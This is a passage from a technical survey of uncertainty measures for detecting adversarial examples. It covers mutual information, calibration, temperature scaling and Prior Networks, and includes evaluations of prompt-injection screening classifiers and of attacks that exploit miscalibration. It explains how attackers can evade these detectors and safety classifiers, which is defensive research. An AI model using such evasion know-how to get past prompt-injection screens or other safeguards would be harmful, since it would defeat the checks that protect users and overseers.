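Predictive entropy is the same for the ambiguous input and the disputed one, because both average to (0.5, 0.5). A detector that uses it will therefore flag a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. Mutual information and softmax variance are zero for the ambiguous input and high for the disputed one. Expected entropy is a poor choice for finding disagreement because it is lower for the disputed input, where each pass gives one class a fairly high probability.

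None of the scores flags the input that the model confidently misclassifies. Each score is computed only from the outputs of the forward passes, and here those outputs look exactly like the ones for an easy, correctly classified image. An attack that brings every pass to the same confident wrong answer therefore evades all of the scores.

The variation ratio loses information because it counts only votes. If half the passes give (0.51, 0.49) and half give (0.49, 0.51), the variation ratio reaches its two-class maximum of 0.5, while mutual information is about 0.0002. If half give (0.95, 0.05) and half give (0.55, 0.45), all the votes agree and the variation ratio is 0, but mutual information is 0.119. The variation ratio would therefore miss an attacked image that changed the probabilities in some passes without changing their votes.

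### Why variance behaves like mutual information

Smith and Gal wanted to know why softmax variance, which has no information-theoretic justification, had worked fairly well in earlier experiments. They write mutual information as

$$I = \sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_{ij}\ln p_{ij} - \bar p_j \ln \bar p_j\right)$$

and replace each logarithm by the first term of its Taylor series, $\ln p \approx p - 1$. The terms that are linear in $p$ cancel, because the $p_{ij}$ average to $\bar p_j$. What remains is

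$$I \approx \sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_{ij}^2 - \bar p_j^2\right) = C\,\hat\sigma^2$$

So the leading term of mutual information is the softmax variance times a constant.

However, $\ln p \approx p-1$ is accurate only when $p$ is near 1, and most class probabilities are not. A better approximation expands $p \ln p$ around each class's own average $\bar p_j$. The first-order term again averages to zero. The second derivative of $p \ln p$ is $1/p$, so the second-order term gives

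$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \frac{\operatorname{Var}_j}{\bar p_j}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(p_{ij}-\bar p_j)^2$$

Mutual information is thus approximately a variance that gives more weight to disagreement about improbable classes. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) derive the same $1/p$ weights from the curvature of the log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. The squared loss has constant curvature, so it leads to an unweighted variance.

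For the disputed input, both approximations give 0.405, against a true value of 0.495. They agree there because the average probabilities are 0.5, which makes the weights equal to 1. They differ when the average prediction is close to certain. Suppose half the passes give (0.999, 0.001) and half give (0.961, 0.039). The variance of each class is 0.00036 and the mutual information is 0.0117. Passes with the same variance around (0.5, 0.5) would have a mutual information of only 0.0007, about one-sixteenth as much. Variance and mutual information can therefore rank inputs differently, and the difference is largest for confident predictions, which attacked images often receive.

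The weighted form also shows that using few passes lowers the score. A variance computed by dividing by $T$ is, on average, $(T-1)/T$ of its true value, so when disagreement is slight, mutual information estimated from five networks is about 20% lower than it would be with unlimited networks. With 20 passes, it is about 5% lower. This hardly matters when every input gets the same number of passes, but it's a reason not to reuse a threshold with a different number of passes.

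### Two ceilings on mutual information

Since expected entropy can't be negative, mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. If the averaged prediction is (0.99, 0.01), mutual information is at most 0.056, whatever the individual passes predict. Smith and Gal note that this helps the attacker. Attacks tend to make the averaged prediction more certain, which keeps mutual information low even if the attacker doesn't know it is being measured.

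Mutual information also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of passes. If one pass is picked at random and a label is drawn from its prediction, mutual information measures how much the label reveals about which pass was picked. Identifying one of $T$ equally likely passes takes only $\ln T$ nats. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses the same bound for a model with a known number of components. The score reaches this bound when each pass is certain of a different class. An ensemble of five networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 therefore cannot score above 1.609, although its predictive entropy can reach 2.303. With two classes, the limit is 0.693 whatever the size of the ensemble.

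### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

Smith and Gal tested on real networks whether mutual information separates ambiguity from unfamiliarity. They took pairs of MNIST digits from different classes and interpolated between them in two ways. In latent space, they encoded both digits with an autoencoder and decoded points along the straight line between the two codes. These images still look like handwriting, and those somewhere in the middle could be read as either digit. In pixel space, they faded one image into the other, so the halfway image doesn't look like handwriting but like two digits printed on top of each other.

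Predictive entropy rose on both routes wherever the class became unclear. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the latent route but peaked clearly in the middle of the pixel route. To check that this wasn't peculiar to one pair, the test was repeated at the halfway point for 3,000 random pairs. The two kinds of halfway image had clearly different distributions of mutual information, but entropy could not separate them.

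This is good evidence for what the score responds to, but it comes from a small dataset and assumes that the autoencoder captures the manifold of digits reasonably well. Nobody had attacked the images, either. A detector based on mutual information would flag a harmless cross-faded digit because the score responds to distance from familiar images, not hostile intent. The score can also miss unfamiliar images. Besides the confident holes described earlier, Smith and Gal's maps of the latent plane contain large regions far from any training digit where entropy is high but mutual information is low.

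### The cats-and-dogs test

Smith and Gal then compared the scores on attacked photographs of cats and dogs, using the dropout network described earlier. They counted both clean and randomly noised photographs as harmless. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each attack, with $\epsilon$ on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Attack | Labels changed | Mutual information | Mutual information, successful attacks only | Predictive entropy |
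|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, $\epsilon = 5$ | 90% | 0.728 | 0.733 | 0.071 |
| MIM, $\epsilon = 5$ | 92% | 0.657 | 0.669 | 0.048 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 5$ | 56% | 0.557 | 0.497 | 0.426 |
| BIM, $\epsilon = 10$ | 92% | 0.708 | 0.723 | 0.069 |
| MIM, $\epsilon = 10$ | 91% | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.053 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 10$ | 55% | 0.529 | 0.491 | 0.480 |

Of the three measures, only mutual information was useful for detecting adversarial examples, and only against the iterative attacks. It was barely better than guessing on FGSM images overall, and no better than guessing on those that changed the predicted label. Smith and Gal suspected that this was connected to FGSM's low success rate but did not establish it.

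A value of 0.071 in the entropy column means that the attacked image had the higher entropy in only 7% of random pairs. Entropy was therefore highly informative, but in the wrong direction, with the network's predictions usually more certain for attacked images than for natural ones. Smith and Gal attributed this to the many ordinary photographs that were ambiguous to the network and so had high entropy without any attack.

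Reversing the alarm to flag images with unusually low entropy would turn 0.071 into 0.929, but the right direction depends on the attack. Under FGSM with $\epsilon = 10$, the reversed score would reach only 0.52. An attacker can also choose how confident the wrong answer is, by stopping BIM early, as Feinman and colleagues did, or by lowering $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Stopping BIM early enough would bring the image's entropy into the range of ordinary photographs, so the reversed alarm would miss it. On harmless inputs, the reversed alarm would flag images the classifier gets right, because an accurate classifier is highly confident about most of them.

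### The errors in that test

The result for mutual information was influential, but it did not hold up when the code was checked. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found three faults in the code Smith and Gal had published.

One mistake concerned batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's features using their mean and variance. The layer should use fixed statistics at prediction time, but the program left it in training mode, where it calculates them from whichever images are processed together. Clean, noisy and attacked images were processed in separate groups, so each group was rescaled by its own statistics, and the detector may have been responding to those rather than to anything about the individual image. This mistake is easy to make with Monte Carlo dropout, because the software setting that keeps dropout on also kept batch normalisation in training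 mode.

The noisy images were also spoiled by a clipping error. Their pixel values ran up to 255, but the program clipped them to between 0 and 1. This erased most of the picture and left the noisy images looking very much alike, with very low mutual information. They counted as harmless, so the detector's ranking them below the attacked photographs raised its ROC-AUC. A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If half the harmless images always score below the attacked ones, and the detector guesses on the other half, its ROC-AUC is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. That is close to the reported 0.728, although Smith and Gal do not give the proportion of noisy images.

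The last fault weakened the attack by applying softmax twice. Standard attack software applies softmax to any network's output to turn logits into probabilities, but a Bayesian network's output is already an average of probabilities. The second softmax turns a prediction of (0.99, 0.01) into roughly (0.73, 0.27), so the attack works from a flattened version of the network's prediction.

After correcting all this, Feng and colleagues repeated the test with $\epsilon = 10$. They measured selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the images that remain after the most uncertain ones are rejected. If the detector works, this accuracy should climb as the rejection rate rises, because the rejected images are mostly attacked ones. It stayed flat or fell, even under the ten-step attack that Smith and Gal had intended, so detection was no better than random. Mutual information had no advantage over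 predictive entropy. With 40 steps, the network rejected more clean photographs than attacked ones. A still stronger attack first fooled the network with dropout switched off and then lowered its uncertainty, which left an accuracy of 2%.

Feng and colleagues do not report a corrected ROC-AUC, and selective accuracy can't be converted into one, so the figures in the table can't be replaced. The mutual information column should no longer count as evidence that the method detects attacks on photographs. The same program produced the entropy column, so its figures are doubtful too, including the 0.32 for the ordinary network under BIM. The MNIST interpolations are a separate experiment, and none of the three faults that Feng and colleagues describe concerns them. They still support the claim that mutual information does not respond to ambiguity, which is weaker than the claim that it detects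 attacks. Feng and colleagues' own experiments with other Bayesian methods gave results consistent with their re-examination.

### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

There is also a theoretical dispute about whether mutual information should be called epistemic uncertainty at all. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and checks them one by one.

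Wimmer and colleagues' main example has two classes and an unlimited number of passes, whose probabilities for the first class are spread evenly from 0 to 1. This spread usually represents complete ignorance, so they expect epistemic uncertainty to be at its maximum. However, mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and expected entropy makes up the other 0.72 bits of the total. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the passes give probability 1 to one class and half give probability 1 to the other. That case involves less ignorance, because the answer is known to be clear-cut. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance.

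This matters less for a detector than it might seem, since the detector is meant to find conflict among the passes, but it does affect the threshold. The evenly spread passes score 0.193 nats, and the disputed input from earlier scores 0.495. A threshold of 0.3 would catch the disputed input, whose passes split cleanly, and miss the input with evenly spread passes, even though the network is completely uncertain about it.

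Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when the passes shift along the scale without spreading out. They compare passes spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 with passes spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85, and report mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The formula gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the effect is real but much smaller than they suggest. The effect comes from the $1/\bar p_j$ weights. They also appear to be mistaken in claiming that mutual information can fail to rise when the passes spread out around an unchanged average. Entropy is concave, so such a spread lowers expected entropy without changing predictive entropy, and mutual information, which is the difference between them, must rise. Their example for this claim also changes the average.

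A deeper objection is to the subtraction itself. A learner that has seen no data should have maximum total uncertainty and maximum epistemic uncertainty. If both are measured on the same scale and aleatoric uncertainty is the difference between them, then aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, even for a coin toss. On this view, expected entropy is only the learner's current estimate of the noise in the data, and that estimate is poor exactly when the learner has seen little data.

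Wimmer and colleagues found some experimental support for this. They trained ensembles of ten networks on growing portions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared them with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the weights of a single network. If expected entropy measures noise in the data, it should not fall much as the training set grows, but it fell in three of four cases. They also trained both methods to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them shapes closer and closer to a square. These shapes are ambiguous, so the added uncertainty should appear in expected entropy. Most of it did under the ensemble, but under the Laplace approximation most of it appeared in mutual information. Random polygons, which belonged to neither class, raised almost only mutual information under the Laplace approximation, but raised both terms under the ensemble.

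The rectangles matter more for detection than the axioms do. Mutual information is supposed to keep a detector from flagging ambiguous images, but with one of the two methods it didn't. Each detector therefore has to be tested on ambiguous images, as Smith and Gal did for dropout.

### Replies and later results

One reply ties each measure to a loss function instead of searching for a single correct measure. According to *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), the log loss gives predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information, and other losses give other sets of three measures. The paper examines which set suits which task, and notes that the entropy-based measures are still the most widely used for classification despite the criticism. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.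 With the squared loss, the epistemic uncertainty for each class is the variance of its probability. Summing over the classes gives softmax variance, up to a constant, which provides a justification for a score that began as a rule of thumb.

Alamri and colleagues take this furthest. They imagine drawing a label from a randomly chosen pass and penalising it by how improbable it is under the true class distribution $p$. With the log loss, the average penalty splits into three parts:

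$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{C} p_{ij}\ln p_j \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p) \;+\; I \;+\; \bar H$$

The choice of loss determines both mutual information and expected entropy, which answers the demand for axioms to justify them. The remaining term is the error of the averaged prediction, which can't be computed from the passes because it depends on the true distribution. Suppose every pass predicts (0.99, 0.01) for the confidently wrong input, and the true distribution is (0.01, 0.99). The error term is then 4.50, expected entropy is 0.056 and mutual information is 0. Nearly all of the loss comes from the term that a detector can't compute, so the decomposition shows why the detector misses this input but doesn't fix the problem.

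They add that whether disagreement counts as "epistemic" depends on what one intends to deploy. If one will pick a single network from the ensemble, disagreement is uncertainty about which to pick, but if one always uses the average, there is no choice to make and the same quantity is part of the average's entropy. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that mutual information is a Bayesian quantity, since it requires the weights to be random.

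Young disputes the link between mutual information and the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Suppose inputs come in two types and all the training data are of the first type, where labels are fair coin tosses. For the second type, a hidden bit fixes the label. Mutual information for a second-type input stays at 0.693 however many first-type examples are added, but a single labelled example of the second type reduces it to zero. Any definition in terms of more data must therefore specify which data. Adversarial images may resemble the second type if ordinary photographs do little to constrain a network away from the manifold. Collecting more photographs would then not settle the network's answers there.

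Young's results on ensembles are more directly relevant to detectors. He finds that disagreement among trained networks can misestimate mutual information in either direction. When training has a single best solution, all the members converge on it and their disagreement vanishes, even if the true mutual information is large. In a version of the two-type problem where the true value was 0.368, the estimate from eight small networks fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. When many solutions fit the data perfectly, disagreement reflects the random initial weights. For linear models with more weights than examples, Young proves that the ensemble's variance is proportional to the square of the initial weights' scale, which the programmer chooses.

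Both cases are simplified, and Young expects practical ensembles to fall between them. Image classifiers trained once on a fixed dataset are closer to the second. A detector can work with scores that are too high or too low, as long as attacked inputs score higher than harmless ones. But if longer training or a different initialisation changes the general level of disagreement, a threshold fitted to one ensemble can't be trusted after retraining.

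## Temperature scaling and calibration against false alarms on ambiguous inputs

Mutual information is zero when every pass gives an ambiguous input the same evenly split class probabilities, but passes seldom agree exactly on real ambiguous images. The softmax function is steepest near a decision boundary, so small differences between passes produce noticeable disagreement there, while the same differences almost disappear far from the boundary, where the function is flatter.

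Suppose an ensemble of two members chooses between two classes. In one member the first class leads by 0.5 logits, and in the other it trails by 0.5. The members give it probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, and the mutual information is 0.030. If the leads are 6.5 and 5.5 instead, the members still differ by 1 logit, but the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.996 and the mutual information is only 0.0003. Attacked images often receive predictions this confident, so a harmless photograph near the decision boundary can have higher mutual information than an attacked image and be wrongly flagged.

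Overconfident networks make this worse, because their large logits push more inputs into the flat part of the softmax. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number. Dividing by 2 in this example changes the two scores to 0.0078 and 0.0014, so the ambiguous image scores about 5.5 times as high as the confident one instead of about 100 times. A detector with an adjustable threshold uses only the order of the inputs' scores, so temperature scaling helps it only if that order changes.

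### Measuring and correcting calibration

If a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

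Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the mean confidence within a bin.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern image classifiers tend to be overconfident. A 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% on CIFAR-100. The researchers attribute the overconfidence to training, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. During one stretch of training on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% even though the predicted probabilities got worse, as measured by log loss.

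Temperature scaling corrects this after training. With $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$, and $\lambda$ for the temperature because $T$ already denotes the number of passes, the new probabilities are

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\lambda)}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy do not change. Fitting the temperature means keeping the weights fixed and choosing the $\lambda$ with the lowest log loss on validation data, which takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10.

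Good calibration does not guarantee a good ranking. A classifier that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence does not distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones.

### When temperature changes the ranking

In a single network with two classes, temperature cannot change how inputs rank by entropy. The probabilities depend only on the difference $d$ between the two logits, and entropy falls steadily as $|d|/\lambda$ grows, so dividing every $d$ by the same $\lambda$ leaves the inputs in the same order. At a matched false positive rate, the detector flags the same inputs as before, and its ROC-AUC does not change.

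The entropy threshold needs adjusting when temperature scaling is used to correct overconfidence. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags predictions with a confidence below 0.80. If the operator keeps that threshold after introducing a temperature of 2, the detector flags every input whose original confidence was below 0.94, which would increase the number of false alarms.

With more classes, raising the temperature can change which of two images has the higher entropy. Suppose a ten-class network receives an image for which two classes tie and the other eight are practically ruled out. The image's entropy is 0.69 at temperature 1 and almost the same at temperature 2. For a second image, one class leads each of the other nine by 5 logits. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 spreads probability over those nine classes and increases the entropy from 0.34 to 1.62, above that of the tied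 image.

Such reorderings have a small measurable effect. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, let classifiers reject their most uncertain inputs and summarised the accuracy on the rest in a score out of 100. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, with entropy as the uncertainty measure, fitting a single temperature improved calibration but lowered this score from 93.87 to 93.35. The network had become slightly worse at identifying its own mistakes.

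### Scaling each ensemble member

One can apply temperature to an ensemble before or after averaging the members' probabilities. Rescaling the averaged probabilities leaves the mutual information between the original members unchanged. Scaling each member's logits before averaging changes it, and can reverse how two inputs rank by mutual information even with only two classes.

The table shows this for two inputs, X and Y, and an ensemble of two members. The probabilities are those of the first class.

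| Temperature | X: probabilities | X: mutual information | Y: probabilities | Y: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.495 | 0.999 and 0.3 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 0.813 and 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.969 and 0.396 | 0.221 |
| 10 | 0.573 and 0.427 | 0.011 | 0.666 and 0.479 | 0.018 |

The reversal happens because the members' logits are farther apart for Y than for X. For X, the first class leads by 2.9 logits in one member and trails by 2.9 in the other, a distance of 5.9. For Y, it leads by 6.9 and trails by 0.8, a distance of 7.8. At temperature 1, the softmax compresses much of the distance for Y, since increasing the lead from 2.9 to 6.9 logits raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.999. At temperature 2, the same increase raises it from 0.813 to 0.969. Raising the temperature shrinks the gap between the members' probabilities by 30% for X but only 18% for Y. The gap remains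 slightly wider for X at temperature 2, so softmax variance still ranks X first. Mutual information already ranks Y first at that temperature because it gives more weight to improbable classes.

At high temperatures, only the distance $\Delta$ between the two members' logit differences matters, and mutual information is approximately $\Delta^2 / (32\lambda^2)$. The two images from the start of the section, both with a distance of 1, would score the same, so the ambiguous one would no longer be more likely to set off the alarm. But false alarms could move to very easy images. If both members correctly favour the first class, one by 12 logits and the other by 18, the distance is 6. At a high enough temperature, this harmless image gets a higher score than X, on which the members contradict each other.

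The best temperature for detection therefore lies between these extremes, and minimizing log loss on clean labels is not particularly likely to find it. If a detector can flag only one of the two inputs, it flags X at temperature 1 and Y at temperature 2, but calibration does not depend on which one was attacked. No temperature can create disagreement between members that produce identical logits.

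### Ranking errors that calibration leaves in place

Deferral means sending a system's most uncertain predictions to a person for review, so it resembles detection. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, studied it on photographs of the retina, where a network labels each pixel as blood vessel or background. One version measured uncertainty by the mutual information of 30 dropout passes, and another by the variance across flipped and rotated copies of the image. Temperature scaling left the ROC-AUC for telling wrong pixels from correct ones at 0.722 for dropout and 0.881 for the copies. It also did not improve calibration, perhaps because calibration was already good and only four images were available for fitting the temperature. The ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.043 for dropout and to 0.039 for the copies. The paper gives slightly different ECE values elsewhere, but they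 show no improvement either.

The unchanged ROC-AUC is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula appears to rescale the average of the passes, which leaves the mutual information between them unchanged whatever the data. Maganti argues that temperature scaling cannot reorder pixels, but scaling each pass separately could have changed their order, as it does for X and Y.

Recalibration does not bring thin vessels to a reviewer's attention when the network confidently labels them as background, because their uncertainty is low. Maganti also says that calibration and deferral have contradictory requirements, because calibration requires errors to be spread out and deferral requires them to be concentrated where uncertainty is high. This overstates the conflict, since a calibrated classifier already makes more errors where it is less confident. It is wrong 40% of the time at a confidence of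 0.6 and 1% of the time at 0.99.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) focuses on false alarms by classifiers that screen text for prompt injections, which are passages meant to override a language model's instructions. The test set included 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, for instance by discussing security or system instructions. Two classifiers fine-tuned from the language models DeBERTa and DistilBERT flagged 38.25% and 47.02% of these prompts, respectively.

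Both classifiers were overconfident, with fitted temperatures of 2.02 and 1.82. Temperature scaling roughly halved their ECE, from 0.0114 to 0.0052 and from 0.0114 to 0.0049, but did not change their false positive rates. Shire and Kim acknowledge that this was inevitable. Their threshold was a probability of 0.5, and dividing a logit by a positive number does not change its sign.

Their test of every possible threshold is better evidence, because in a two-class network each threshold after scaling corresponds to one before scaling. When they required an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of at least 0.95, the lowest average false positive rates on harmless lookalikes from public sources were 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT. Most of these false alarms were not borderline. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of all harmless lookalikes an attack probability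 of at least 0.9.

Training on more data helped where temperature scaling did not, but only on prompts similar to the new examples. Training DeBERTa on 419 additional harmless lookalikes cut its false positive rate from 48.1% to 0.1% on prompts the researchers wrote in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public sources.

Neither study measured how temperature affects disagreement on adversarial images, but they show that a lower calibration error is not evidence of fewer false alarms.

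### One temperature for overlapping classes

Ambiguous inputs also limit how well a single temperature can calibrate a network. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) analyses a problem with $k$ classes arranged in pairs, where the two classes in each pair partly overlap. In the overlap, the correct probability is one half for each class in the pair and zero for every other class. But a network that fits its training data perfectly is confident in the label of the nearest training example. Raising the temperature moves probability from that class to all the others, including the impossible ones.

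As a simplified example, suppose an input is equally likely to belong to either of two classes out of ten, but the network gives one of them a high logit and the other nine classes equal, lower ones. The best temperature for this input gives the favoured class the correct probability of 1/2, but gives the second plausible class only 1/18, the same as each of the other eight. The KL divergence from the correct probabilities is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 1.10$, compared with 1.61 for a uniform guess over all ten classes. With $k$ classes, the divergence at the best temperature is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(k-1)$, which grows without limit as $k$ increases.

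Chidambaram and Ge prove a lower bound for a one-dimensional version in which each class covers an interval of length 1 and paired classes overlap by $1-\alpha$. They assume that the logits change little close to training points. Even if one chooses the temperature with full knowledge of the true probabilities, the average divergence is at least of order

$$\left(1 - \alpha - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)\log k$$

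When there are many classes with a fixed overlap, temperature scaling is no better than random guessing. Changing how the network is trained can work better. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of images with correspondingly blended labels, reportedly gives much better calibration on image datasets with added label noise.

An ensemble can produce false alarms on images that fall where two classes overlap. Separately trained members may each be confident but choose different classes, so the mutual information is as high as for an unfamiliar input, even though the image is only ambiguous. A higher temperature lowers the mutual information, but it also lowers it for attacked images on which the members disagree in the same way.

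### A temperature for each input

Choosing a separate temperature for each input does not remove the problem with overlapping classes, since the ten-class calculation already used the best temperature for that input. But it can treat easy and difficult inputs differently, whereas a single temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, including correct ones that were not confident enough.

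Joy and colleagues predict the temperature from the classifier's internal features. A variational autoencoder learns a cluster of features for each class, and a small network converts an image's likelihood under each cluster into a temperature. They train both on held-out images, keeping the classifier fixed. Training lowers the temperature for images the classifier gets right and raises it for those it gets wrong. The classifier's own training images would be unsuitable because it gets nearly all of them right, so the temperature would keep falling.

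On CIFAR-100, a wide residual network had an ECE of 5.76% before scaling, 3.76% with a single temperature and 2.95% with individual temperatures. Individual temperatures also improved the ranking in some cases. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 50-layer network's confidence-based rejection score was 79.84 without scaling, 79.58 with a single temperature and 81.26 with individual temperatures. The first two scores varied by about two points between training runs, so the gain is suggestive but not conclusive.

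The predicted temperature responds to ambiguity. When Joy and colleagues moved gradually from the average features of cars to those of birds, the temperature rose in between. It remained high from cats to dogs, possibly because a real image could have a mixture of cat and dog features.

For an input near a decision boundary, a high temperature tends to raise predictive entropy, which makes a false alarm more likely if the detector uses that score. If the detector uses mutual information instead, and all members of the ensemble share the temperature, a high temperature brings their probabilities closer together. This lowers the mutual information and makes a false alarm less likely. It would also lower the mutual information for an attacked image near the boundary, so the detector might miss it.

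### Calibration under attack

A temperature fitted to clean images does not make a network calibrated on attacked ones. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, and calibration is an average over that distribution. An attacker chooses inputs because the network gets them wrong, so that average does not describe them. Image corruption can also worsen calibration without an attacker. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial noise, blur and weather effects, Joy and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.72% after ordinary temperature scaling, against 1.41% on clean images. Using a separate temperature for each image reduced the error to 10.86% on the corrupted images and 1.13% on the clean ones.

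An attacker who knows the temperature can also compensate for it. Scaling does not change the predicted class, so every altered image that fooled a single network before scaling still fools it afterwards. In a two-class network, the attacker needs a lead of 4.6 logits at temperature 1 and 9.2 at temperature 2 to give a wrong class a probability of 0.99. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, this means doubling $\kappa$, which usually requires a larger change to the image.

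Extreme temperatures can make a classifier look robust. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) changed only the prediction-time temperature of a DeBERTa classifier of film reviews, then ran four standard attacks that alter words or characters. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Temperature of 1 | Very low temperature | Very high temperature |
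|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.21% |
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 20.98% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 25.17% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 32.18% |

Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 88.96% at all three temperatures. The weights and the predicted label for any given text were the same, so every alteration that succeeded at temperature 1 would also have worked at the other two, but the attacks failed to find many of them. These attacks try small edits and look for ones that reduce confidence in the correct class. At the very high temperature, average confidence was 50.00007% on clean reviews and 50.00004% on those altered by PWWS, so the attack had almost no change in confidence to guide it. At the very low temperature, confidence was close to 100% for nearly every text, which left the attack with similarly little guidance.

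The attacker can counter this by rescaling the model's outputs to a moderate temperature before searching, which according to Raina and colleagues removes most of the apparent gain. They also found that some forms of adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples, accidentally produced extremely overconfident models by normalising the gradients. With one such method, accuracy under the PWWS attack was 64.45% with normalised gradients and 26.70% without.

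The doubled softmax in Smith and Gal's code weakened their attack in a similar way. A fair test of a temperature-scaled detector must therefore let the attacker choose the search temperature, whatever temperature the detector uses.

Raising the temperature during training, by contrast, changes the weights the model learns. Raina and colleagues report that this improved robustness to unseen attacks, both alone and combined with adversarial training, and they consider the gain genuine.

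## Training a network to report uncertainty under attack

Disagreement is only a by-product in dropout networks and ensembles, which are trained to make correct predictions on the training images. Nothing in the loss requires their predictions to diverge on attacked images, and the confident holes on Smith and Gal's maps show that they sometimes don't. Several research groups have therefore trained networks explicitly to be uncertain, by adding unfamiliar, noisy or attacked images to the training data and penalising confident predictions on them.

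### A network that outputs a distribution over predictions

The most direct version is the Prior Network, which Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, applied to detection. An ensemble gives $T$ lists of class probabilities for an input. A Prior Network gives a whole distribution over such lists in one forward pass. The distribution is a Dirichlet, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ for each of the $C$ classes:

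$$p(\pi \mid \alpha) \;\propto\; \prod_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c^{\alpha_c - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \alpha_c$$

Here $\pi$ is a list of class probabilities. The average prediction gives class $c$ the probability $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$. The sum $\alpha_0$, called the precision, determines how tightly the distribution clusters around that average.

The network computes each Dirichlet parameter as $\alpha_c = \exp(z_c)$, where $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, so the average prediction is the ordinary softmax. Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, and a Prior Network uses that level to represent its certainty. For example, adding 3.9 to both logits of a two-class network leaves the softmax unchanged but multiplies both Dirichlet parameters by about 50.

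Mutual information, which for an ensemble measures disagreement among the members, now has an exact formula that requires no sampling:

$$I = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\left[\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0} + \psi(\alpha_0+1) - \psi(\alpha_c+1)\right]$$

The function $\psi$ is the digamma function, and the difference between its values at two whole numbers is a sum of fractions. With parameters (1, 1), the expected entropy is $\psi(3)-\psi(2) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. With (50, 50), it is $\tfrac{1}{51} + \tfrac{1}{52} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{100} \approx 0.688$.

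| Parameters | Average prediction | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| (50, 50) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| (99, 1) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.004 |

The parameters (1, 1) make every split between the two classes equally probable. This is Wimmer and colleagues' example of complete ignorance, so the mutual information is again 0.193. With (50, 50), nearly all the probability lies close to an even split, as it should for a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. Predictive entropy is the same for both, but mutual information is almost 40 times as high for the unfamiliar input as for the ambiguous one. An attacker wants an output like the one in the last row, but in favour of the wrong class, and training has to keep attacked images from producing such an output.

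### Training targets and the direction of the divergence

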